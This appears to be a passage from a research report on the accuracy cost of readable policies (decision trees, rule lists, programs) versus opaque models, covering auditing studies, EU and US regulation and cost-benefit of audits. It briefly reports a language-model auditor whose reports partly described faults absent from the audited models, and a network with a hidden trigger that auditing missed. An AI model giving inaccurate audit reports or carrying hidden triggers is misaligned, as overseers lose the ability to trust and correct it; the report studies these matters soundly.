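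The cost need not rise steadily even within one family of tasks. Vos and Verwer (2023) computed trees of several sizes for three frozen-lake maps. The table gives the capability cost of the best tree they found, relative to the optimal policy.

| Map | States | 2 leaves | 4 leaves | 8 leaves | 16 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 81% | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| 8×8 | 64 | 26% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
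| 12×12 | 144 | 94% | 66% | at most 32% | at most 19% |

The solver proved its trees optimal except in the two cells marked "at most". With two or four leaves, the middle-sized map has by far the lowest cost, probably because a player can walk along the top and down the right-hand edge without meeting a hole, and a very small tree can nearly describe that route. On the 4×4 map, holes block the right-hand edge.

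### Parity

Parity shows how much the cost depends on the language of the policy. It is the odd-or-even problem from the discussion of Rashomon sets, where ten yes-or-no inputs needed a tree with 1,024 leaves. For *n* inputs, or bits, a perfect tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves. In Python, one line is enough for any number of bits:

```
answer = (sum(bits) % 2 == 1)
```

An oblique tree is in between in size. It can compare the sum of the bits with 0.5, 1.5 and so on, so it needs one leaf for each possible sum, or 11 leaves for ten bits.

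Suppose a regulator allows trees with at most eight leaves and one bit per test, and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf is always right if the path to it tests every bit. Any other leaf is right half the time, because changing one untested bit changes the answer. The capability cost of the best tree is then the share of inputs that reach a leaf with an untested bit.

| Bits | Leaves for a perfect tree | Cost of the best 8-leaf tree | Cost of the one-line program |
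|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 63% | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 88% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 94% | 0% |
| 7 | 128 | 98% | 0% |
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 0% |

The capability cost rises from zero to 63% when the task grows by one bit. The entire cost arises because the form used for the auditable policy cannot represent a better one, so better training would not reduce it, but a different form of policy would eliminate it.

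Poor training can add a large search gap even when the tree is big enough. On Vos and Verwer's XOR task, which is parity with two inputs, their solver found a perfect tree with four leaves. A tree trained by imitation scored 13 out of 100 with four leaves, 34 with eight and 90 with 16, and it needed the extra leaves only to make up for badly chosen tests.

Almost all possible tasks with ten yes-or-no inputs need a program longer than 100 characters. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to each of the 1,024 input combinations, but fewer than 2⁷⁰¹ programs of up to 100 standard characters. Tasks that people care about are rarely as random as most of these assignments. Still, a task has a short policy only if it has a regularity that the language can express, and the number of inputs is not enough to tell whether it does.

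### Mazes with many obstacles

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a readable policy can be optimal for a family of tasks. Their mazes have *d* dimensions, a goal and *k* obstacles, which are rectangles in two dimensions and boxes in three. The player moves one step at a time parallel to an axis and tries to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree with linear tests, and the tree's depth is at most a constant multiple of log *k* + 2^*d*.

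In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend each side of each obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. There are at most 2*k* + 1 lines in each direction, and every cell between them is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the distance to the goal from each point where two lines cross.
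3. Build a tree that finds the player's cell by binary search, in which each test rules out about half of the remaining lines.
4. For each corner of that cell, add the steps needed to reach it to its known distance from the goal. Send the player to the corner with the lowest total.

The central step of the proof shows that going through a corner never makes the route longer. If a shortest route crosses a cell's edge away from a corner, the player can move the crossing point along the edge to a corner without adding steps. Inside a cell, the number of steps to a corner is a linear function of the player's coordinates, so comparing two corners takes one linear test.

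The table gives upper limits for this construction, found by counting the tests in the binary search and the comparisons between corners.

| Obstacles | Dimensions | Tests per decision | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 13 | 484 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 25 | 4 million |
| 10 | 3 | 22 | 10,648 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,073 | 27 trillion |

A hundredfold increase in obstacles only about doubles the number of tests per decision. Adding dimensions increases the work much more, because each one doubles the number of corners to compare. If the starting position has at most *n* nonzero coordinates, the term 2^*d* falls to 2^*n*.

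The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its size. In this construction, each free cell needs at least one leaf of its own, so the tree for 1,000 obstacles could have millions of leaves. A person could trace any one decision in 25 steps but could not read the whole policy. Smaller trees may well exist, since neighbouring cells often need the same action. Mansour and colleagues leave open how far the depth can be reduced. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues cite the theorem as an example of work that claims interpretability without evaluating it.

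A program could be far shorter than the tree. It could store the list of obstacles and run the shortest-path algorithm before each move, so the code would be the same length for ten obstacles as for 1,000. But tracing a decision by hand would mean carrying out the entire search. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves upper limits on the size of optimal programs for a class of grid worlds, and notes that there is very little theory on how large the best programmatic policies are.

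### Length, noise and perception

The number of steps to the goal does not appear in the maze theorem. A player can start a million steps away without the tree needing more tests, so a long task does not by itself create a representation gap. Length mostly affects the search, because copying errors have more time to accumulate and rewards can come too late to guide training, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

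The effect of noise depends on its kind. Mansour and colleagues show that the optimal policy stays the same if every move has an equal chance of failing and leaving the player in place, because all routes then take longer by the same factor. If moves can slip sideways, the best action may depend on what lies next to the path. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a maze in which 10% of moves go astray. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels of tests, while the best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps, 4% more. Noise in recorded outcomes can even favour small models when data are scarce, as it does in predictions about people.

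None of these experiments measures the effect of perception, because the policies all receive named quantities as input. For tasks that start from images, how much capability is lost depends largely on whether the vision network must be readable too, as with the robot programs described earlier.

### Why no single scaling law covers every form

Exact results for small trees already rule out a single curve that would predict capability cost from the size budget on every task, the way a smooth curve predicts a language model's loss from compute. On the three-dimensional navigation task in Vos and Verwer's 2023 study, the best tree had a capability cost of 100% with two leaves, 94% with four and zero with eight. On the 8×8 frozen lake, four leaves were enough for most of the improvement.

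*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves a more general result for yes-or-no questions, which is that exactly one of three cases holds for any given set of simple tests and target rule. For example, the only tests available might compare a number *x* with a threshold.

- No tree gets arbitrarily close to the target. This happens if the answer depends on some other quantity *y*.
- Trees can get as close as desired, but no general formula says how deep they must be for a given accuracy. An example is whether the whole-number part of *x* is odd. A few tests are enough if *x* is always between 0 and 4, but data spread over a million intervals need an enormous tree.
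- A tree of some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any data. Two levels of tests can determine whether *x* is between 2 and 5.

There is no fourth case in which the required depth grows at a steady, predictable rate for all data, though such a rate can exist under extra assumptions. For example, *Scheduling That Speaks* has a theorem in which a program's error falls exponentially with its depth. The theorem relies on an assumption about the task that parity would violate, because a tree for ten-bit parity gains nothing from its first nine levels of tests.

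The size of a policy is also measured in different units depending on its form. One line of code can replace a thousand decision-tree leaves when computing parity, while a line that only names an action does less than a single test in a tree. For readable language models, researchers have fitted curves against compute, and there is no obvious way to convert these into leaves or lines.

### The missing experiment

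No published study has varied difficulty step by step within one family of tasks while keeping the size budgets fixed and the reference strong. The frozen-lake results come closest, but they cover only three maps with different layouts, one form of policy, and exact or imitation training.

In a better experiment, researchers could generate several hundred random mazes with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 obstacles. At each obstacle count, they would train trees with 8, 32 and 128 leaves and programs with 10, 50 and 200 lines, using several methods for each. They could compute the optimal policy for every maze, and for the smallest trees they could use a solver to separate the representation gap from the search gap. They would then repeat the experiment, changing one other property at a time, such as the number of dimensions, the chance of slipping, the distance to the goal, or whether the policy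 receives coordinates or an image.

For harder tasks, where nobody can compute the optimum, the reference would need enough training at every level of difficulty. Suppose the best possible score is always 100 and random play scores 0. As the task gets harder, a readable policy scores 90, 60 and 30, while a neural network with a fixed training budget scores 100, 70 and 35. Relative to the network, the cost of readability is 10%, 14% and 14%, so it seems to level off, but relative to the best possible score it rises from 10% to 40% and then to 70%.

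The same experiment could test the regression result directly by adding input variables unrelated to the task. The best possible tree would not change, so any increase in cost would be a search gap, meaning that training had failed to find that tree. If the cost rose as steeply as it does between Pong and Seaquest, better training methods might make small policies work on Seaquest too. If it barely rose, the number of variables in the 2025 study was probably a proxy for something else, such as how many different situations the player has to handle.

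## Whether people can audit these forms in practice

A low capability cost matters little unless a person can audit a policy of the size needed to achieve it. Allowing more leaves or lines usually lowers the cost but makes the policy harder to audit. VIPER's cost on Pong reached zero only when its tree had 385 leaves, so that result should be reported with the tree's size.

*ReShap* (2026) distils game-playing networks into trees and linear rules. On Ms. Pac-Man, its full trees matched the returns of two networks almost exactly, but the trees printed for the reader are pruned to at most three tests on any path, and so at most eight leaves. Someone who checks a printed tree has therefore checked a different policy from the one that was scored. The tests, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, are also hard to interpret because they compare unnamed quantities that a neural network extracts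 from the screen.

### Tracing a policy and noticing its mistakes

Kohler and colleagues cite user studies that found trees more interpretable than linear rules, oblique trees and neural networks. They add that, according to surveys of the field, researchers should test every belief about interpretability on users. Because user studies are slow and expensive, many papers instead measure a policy's size in leaves or bytes.

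In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave fifteen people a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for CartPole, and asked them to work out what each would do in five situations. Participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable. The network had been simplified by reducing each weight to one of two values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it. The tree scored 499.5 out of 500 and the rule list 414, for capability costs of about 0.1% and 18%. The study did not include the LunarLander policies, where the readable tree averaged −88 and the network 88. It also analysed only times and ratings, not how often people predicted the right action.

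In the *ReShap* study, 50 participants traced a Ms. Pac-Man tree in four game states. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts by testing feature 13, so it is unclear which tree the participants traced.

Neither study asked anyone to find a fault. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer. It reports four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. For all but one apartment, every version gave the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

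People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

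The effect appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout.

This is discouraging for a loan officer who is supposed to catch a model's errors one case at a time, but less so for an auditor who studies the rule before anyone uses it. The researchers had in effect done such an audit when they read the weights, saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants were also laypeople, and none of them saw a tree, a rule list or a policy with more than one step.

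### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test an auditor by planting faults in models and counting how many the auditor finds. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict outcomes after a stroke, although their auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and not a person. For each of two outcomes, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, so the readable ones had no capability cost. Liu and Yang then made 24 faulty copies, each of which underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis.

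GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patient records and read the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, one of the most readable models, where the fault was the smallest of the reversals.

An auditor therefore did not need to read the rule to find these faults. But the faults were large and affected many patients, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A fault that appears only for one rare combination of inputs might be easy to see in a short rule list, but queries are less likely to reveal it. Reading raw weights doesn't reliably reveal such faults either. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave a language model the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. The model identified the broken rule in all 15 networks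 with a confounded rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of three with a hidden trigger. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to.

The auditor also raised many false alarms. In Liu and Yang's test, a program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described jumps in risk that were real but small, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. A person would have to sort through the failed reports. The auditor reported an average of 22.5 problems per run for the EBMs, more than for either opaque model, because an EBM's curves consist of many small steps. The average for the logistic regressions was 1.5.

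Koike (2026), in *BAM*, similarly objects that when additive models include pairs of inputs, the plots for those pairs are often too irregular to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each plot to a single smooth peak. On six datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. The 0.3% capability cost in Krishnamoorthy's comparison is for EBMs, whose pair plots are of the irregular kind, so an auditor who needs simpler plots may have to accept a slightly higher cost.

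### Programs and review capacity

Programs are harder to judge by size than trees are. Weng argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that line count is a poor guide and that "coupling complexity" matters instead, meaning how many interdependent rules, states and past constraints someone must consider when changing the code. A 500-line policy with separate modules and good tests may be easier to maintain than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other. Weng was writing about coding agents that maintain programs, but auditors face the same difficulty. They can check ten independent rules one at a time, but if each rule can be on or off and all affect one another, there are 1,024 combinations to check.

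In Weng's Breakout program, the rule that breaks the ball out of loops also pulled the paddle out of position for the last few bricks, until the agent added another rule to weaken the first. Someone who read only the loop-breaking rule would have had no reason to object to it.

Organisations also need enough people to do the reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of proposed code changes were labelled as AI-written. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

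| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The study measured how much people reviewed, not how many faults they caught. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The code was also ordinary business software. A company could carefully review one 59-line controller that it will use for years. If an agent rewrites the controller every week, reviewers may approve new versions without comment, as reviewers in the study increasingly did.

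### Language models as readers

Language models could take over some of the reading. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use them to grade how understandable a program is:

1. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in plain language, without going line by line.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon and rejects it if there is any.
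3. A third copy writes a new program from the explanation alone, in five attempts.
4. Ordinary software compares the behaviour of the new programs with the original and keeps the best match.

In one test on 20 machine-written programs for a strategy game, programs rebuilt from explanations chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 87% when 10 lines with no effect on behaviour were added to each original, and to 73% with 23 such lines. A program picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original 73% of the time, so by this measure the explanations no longer helped.

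A good grade does not show that people can understand the program. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may have more information about the game than the intended readers do, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. Today's models are much better at reading code than GPT-4 was, so programs that few people could follow would probably get high grades. The grade can also miss rare but dangerous behaviour, because a rebuilt program without that behaviour still agrees with the original almost everywhere.

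Using one language model to write, explain and approve a policy adds a further risk, because one misreading of the task could affect all three steps. Liu and Yang suggest that the language model should only list possible faults, and that an ordinary program should test each one on the audited model before a person reads it. This filters out false reports but misses any fault the language model doesn't list.

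### Faults that survive a readable form

Some faults are not visible in the rule because they depend on facts about the world.

A rule list can disadvantage an ethnic group without mentioning ethnicity, by using stand-in variables. Suppose a lender's list refuses applicants from certain postcodes, where 60% of one ethnic group lives but only 10% of everyone else. This rule refuses members of that group six times as often. A reader can see the postcode test and suspect a problem, but needs population data to know how much harm it does. The problem is harder to spot when several harmless-looking variables identify the group only in combination.

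Harm can build up over time from actions that are each reasonable by themselves. Suppose an insulin pump checks blood sugar every five minutes and gives one unit whenever the level is too high. If insulin takes an hour to work, the pump gives 12 units before the first has any effect, and the patient's blood sugar may then fall dangerously low. Someone reading the rule has to know about the delay to see the danger, because the rule doesn't mention it. Weng's Breakout program had a harmless fault of this type when a series of good returns kept the ball in a loop.

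The two apartment-price models in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments were almost equally accurate, but their weights suggest different explanations of prices. The eight-input model gives the total number of rooms a negative weight. This compensates for bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model also counts separately, but a reader could take it to mean that buyers dislike rooms. The two-input model does not use the number of rooms. Each model's weights correctly describe how it calculates prices, but neither set is a reliable account of what buyers want.

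Liu and Yang measured how often this kind of reading goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra read the eight models without planted faults and extracted 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% of them replicated in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An auditor can therefore learn from a readable model what it will predict, but needs other evidence to know whether a pattern in it is real.

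### What automated proof adds

When a decision tree is too large for a person to read in full, a program can still prove some of its properties. Each leaf of an ordinary tree corresponds to a short list of inequalities. To prove that the tree never takes a forbidden action in certain states, the program goes through the leaves that choose that action and checks that none of those states can reach them. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves, so a computer can check thousands of them.

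One path in *ReShap*'s printed tree for LunarLander is a simple example:

```
if vertical speed ≤ -0.05:
    if rate of turn ≤ 0.02:
        if vertical speed ≤ -0.1:  fire main engine
```

A negative vertical speed means the craft is falling. An auditor might want to prove that the policy fires the main engine whenever the vertical speed is −0.1 or lower and the rate of turn is at most 0.02. Every such state passes all three tests, so the property holds for the printed tree. The proof does not cover the full tree, which can have further tests below this leaf, but a program could repeat the check there.

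The property is inadequate, however. None of the three tests involves the craft's angle. If the craft is upside down, the main engine pushes it towards the ground, so the printed tree makes the crash worse while still satisfying the property. A solver would not report this, because the property does not mention the angle. Someone who understands the craft has to think of that case and write it into the property.

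The same limit applies to other automated checks. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to audit their stroke models, and it found all 24 planted faults, more than GPT-6 Astra did. But they knew which three kinds of fault to look for, wrote tests only for those, and gave the script a list of risk factors whose direction of effect was already established.

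## When a regulator could require an auditable form

The European Union's AI Act and US rules on credit and banking regulate what a company must document, explain and supervise, but a company that meets those duties can use an opaque model. A regulator who wanted to require auditable policies would therefore need a new rule, and would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

### The EU AI Act

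Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Three articles come closest to regulating how readable a system must be.

| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker must make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
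| 14 | The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use | The same dates |
| 86 | An organisation that uses an Annex III system must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person whom it seriously affects | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14 just before they were due to apply to Annex III systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), one reason was that the technical standards for complying with the act were late.

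*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent", but this does not appear to rule out opaque models. The article's detailed requirements concern the instructions that come with a system. The maker must state the system's accuracy and known risks, but must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems will have no such ability. The 2026 regulation's list for the bodies that certify high-risk systems also has separate codes for expert systems, machine learning and generative AI, so legislators evidently expect companies to submit all of these forms. *Article 14*, in the Commission's text, does not require a readable form either. A person can oversee a system by watching its outputs and overriding them, without being able to read its rule.

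*Article 86*, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", but only of individual decisions. Legislators did not postpone this right, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The right may therefore have little practical effect for now.

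The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that this right to explanation will have limited impact because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar one. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The wording of Article 86 does not clearly settle this either.

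AI in medical devices must still meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements by 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). AI in machinery no longer has to, because legislators moved it to the machinery sector's own rules. The maker of an insulin pump controlled by a neural network would have to document how well the pump works and design it so that people can oversee it, but would not have to replace the network with a rule that a doctor can read. The Commission can relax a requirement where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

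### US credit and banking rules

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to explain refusals. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't just write that the applicant's credit score was too low.

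According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. Here is a hypothetical example:

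| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | none |

The lender would give payment history and length of residence as the reasons. A scorecard or an additive model supplies these points directly. With a neural network, the lender needs a second method to estimate how much each input mattered, and that estimate may be wrong. Regulation B therefore makes readable models more convenient, but it doesn't require them.

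In 2023, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify. The agency withdrew the two circulars behind this statement on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation still requires accurate reasons.

Another change reduces what a lender's auditor could do with a readable rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that amendments effective from 21 July 2026 removed all references to disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact is discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. An auditor who found that a postcode test excluded mostly one ethnic group would now have a weaker case, unless the courts reject the CFPB's interpretation of the law.

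On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, treats complexity as a source of risk. It suggests that banks can check some models with interpretability measures or by comparing them with other models. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

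The guidance does not cover rule-based software without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank's handwritten list of refusal rules might therefore fall outside it, while a similar list that CORELS learned from data would presumably be covered. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

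### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposed two rules that would make companies consider readable models. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. Selling an opaque model in that situation could count as false advertising. Rudin expected the stricter rule to exclude proprietary models for predicting reoffending, and possibly some for credit scoring, but warned that a ban that was too broad could discourage companies from building useful products.

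The milder rule would let companies introduce opaque models but require them to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability. Companies would also have to try readable methods, which they might otherwise never do.

The stricter rule puts the burden of proof on the seller, who could offer an opaque model only if no readable one did as well. For most kinds of model, nobody can prove this, because a failed search does not show that no such readable model exists. A regulator could make the rule workable by splitting the burden. The seller would document a serious search, and anyone else could refute the seller's claim by producing a readable model that scored as well on the same test. Researchers were able to do this for COMPAS because they had court data from Florida. Banks keep their loan records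 private, so the regulator would have to hold a copy or give approved researchers access.

### How a seller could make readable models look bad

Under either rule, a seller of opaque models benefits if the readable alternative scores badly. One way to arrange this is to choose an unreasonable penalty on size. CORELS and similar algorithms look for the model that minimises

```
training error + λ × size
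```

where λ is the amount of extra error the analyst would accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A seller could set λ to 0.05 and report the accuracy of a list with hardly any rules left.

A seller could also weaken the readable model by using a greedy algorithm, leaving out useful columns, or tuning it for a minute after spending weeks on the opaque one. Suppose the opaque model has an AUC of 0.80, the seller's hastily built tree has 0.74, and a careful search would have found a tree with 0.79. The seller would report a capability cost of 20%, but the true cost is at most about 3%, and the rest is a search gap.

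A regulator could reduce this problem by naming several readable methods that sellers must try, requiring equal tuning, and testing the results on data that sellers have not seen. For some short rule lists, the regulator could also require proof that the search was complete. CORELS took less than a minute to find a provably optimal list for the Florida data. Such a proof covers only the columns and the λ that the seller chose, so the regulator would have to check those too.

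The regulator must also define "equally well" by deciding how large an advantage justifies an opaque model. With enough test cases, even a 0.1-point advantage is statistically detectable, and a seller could use it to escape the ban. Outsiders could make readable models look better than they are by trying thousands and submitting the one that happened to score best. Testing the submitted model on fresh data would prevent this.

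### Objections and replies

Losing accuracy harms people too. If a readable triage rule misses more heart attacks, some patients will die because of the requirement. Rudin's stricter rule avoids this by applying only where a readable model does equally well. Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data and build better models. Rudin's reply has weakened since 2018, because foundation models now predict better than readable models on many tabular datasets. The harm from lost accuracy is a good reason to reject a blanket requirement, unless audits prevent more harm than that.

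Companies also worry that people will game a rule they can read. Rudin replies that a system is usually open to gaming because it is badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy. This is reasonable for factors such as paying bills on time, but not for fraud detection. If a bank flags transfers above $9,000, a thief who knows this can send two transfers of $5,000. In such cases, the regulator could read the rule without publishing it.

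Confidential inspection would also protect trade secrets. The EU's AI Act already preserves trade-secret protection alongside some of the duties that companies in the supply chain owe one another, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. COMPAS shows that secrecy and complexity are separate problems. Based on COMPAS's documentation, Rudin thinks the model would be readable if its owner published it. A regulator could inspect COMPAS in confidence, but defendants still couldn't check their own scores.

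Rudin would prefer that developers be paid a lump sum and their models published. She concedes that some companies might then build less, and gives the example of BreezoMeter, whose air-quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. BreezoMeter might not have developed the model under a transparency requirement. But the model rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerously bad, and outsiders could not find out why.

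A law that names a particular form could also block progress. If a regulator had required point scores in 2000, lenders could not now use the more accurate EBMs. Rudin does not propose a particular form and thinks each field needs its own definition of interpretability. But a vague definition would let a seller describe an additive model with 2,000 table cells as readable. The regulator could instead set a size limit and a reading test for each use, and revise them every few years. The milder rule is less likely to block progress because companies could still deploy any new kind of model.

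Some defenders of opaque models think better explanations would be enough, such as a lender telling an applicant, "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. This kind of explanation also doesn't help a loan officer or judge decide how much weight to give a fact that isn't in the database.

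### How many errors an audit must prevent

If a lender or a hospital makes 100,000 decisions a year, a readable policy that is one percentage point less accurate than the best opaque one makes 1,000 more errors a year. To justify this, an audit has to prevent enough systematic errors, which are wrong decisions caused by the same fault in the policy. Only faults that accuracy tests miss count here, such as the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers risk. Fixing a fault that the tests detect would raise the policy's measured accuracy and so reduce the one-point loss.

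The number of systematic errors that the audit must prevent each year is

```
(extra errors × cost of each + cost of the audit) / cost of each systematic error
```

In the hypothetical cases below, the audit costs $100,000 a year, and each fault causes 250 wrong decisions a year.

| Case | Cost of an extra error | Cost of a systematic error | Systematic errors to prevent | Equivalent number of faults |
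|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, all errors equally bad | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,100 | 4.4 |
| Loans, systematic errors worse | $1,000 | $4,000 | 275 | 1.1 |
| Triage, all errors equally bad | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1,002 | 4.0 |
| Triage, systematic errors worse | $2,000 | $50,000 | 42 | 0.2 |
| Triage, extra errors worse | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10,020 | 40 |

Systematic errors in lending could do more harm because they fall repeatedly on the same people, who may be refused by every lender that uses the model. In the fourth case, the extra errors mostly make patients wait a little longer, while the fault results in emergency patients being sent home. Finding and correcting one such fault would prevent several times as much harm as the lost accuracy causes. In the last case, the extra errors are missed emergencies and the fault only leads to unnecessary tests, so the audit would have to find 40 faults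 to make up for the lost accuracy.

Higher stakes alone barely change whether a regulator should require an auditable form. An error costs fifty times as much in the first triage case as in the first loan case, yet the audit must prevent about the same number of errors to be worthwhile. Higher stakes make the price of the audit less important, but they increase the harm from lost accuracy as much as the benefit of catching faults. A regulator therefore cannot justify the requirement by the importance of a decision alone. Reading the policy must reveal either many faults or faults that are worse than ordinary errors.

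The size of the accuracy loss matters much more. If the loss in the first loan case were 0.1 points, the audit would have to prevent 200 errors, fewer than one fault causes. If there were no loss, as may be true for predicting rearrest in Florida, the audit would have to prevent only 100 errors to cover its price.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors people suffer. Suppose the 1,000 extra triage errors consist of 980 needless urgent referrals, at $500 each, and 20 missed emergencies, at $50,000 each. They cost $1.49 million in total. If there were instead 900 needless referrals and 100 missed emergencies, accuracy would be the same but the total would be $5.45 million. A hospital might be able to reduce this cost by lowering the score at which the readable policy classifies a case as urgent, even if that made the policy less accurate overall.

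The table is too favourable to readable policies because it assumes that nobody would find any of the faults in an opaque model. Liu and Yang's auditor found most of the planted faults just by querying the models. If auditors catch 90% of faults in a readable policy and 60% in an opaque one, readability helps them catch only an extra 30% of the faults, which prevents an average of 75 errors per fault. If both audits cost the same, the first loan policy would then need to contain about 13 faults, instead of four, to make up for its 1,000 extra errors. Catching a fault at the start also prevents fewer errors, only about 62, if complaints would expose it after three months anyway.

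To do this calculation for a real product, a regulator needs to know how accurate the best readable model is and how many more faults auditors find in it than in the opaque one. None of the rules described above require companies to publish either figure. Rudin's milder rule would provide the first, and regulators could estimate the second by planting faults in both models. They could then impose the stricter rule on uses where, given a realistic number of faults, better auditing would make up for the lost accuracy.

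## When an AI lab could require an auditable form

An AI lab can require readability without waiting for a law. How much capability it loses depends mostly on what the requirement covers. The lab could require its general model to be readable, or only the narrow components around the model, such as the code that decides whether an agent may make a payment. Or it could audit a program written by an opaque model and deploy that program in place of the model.

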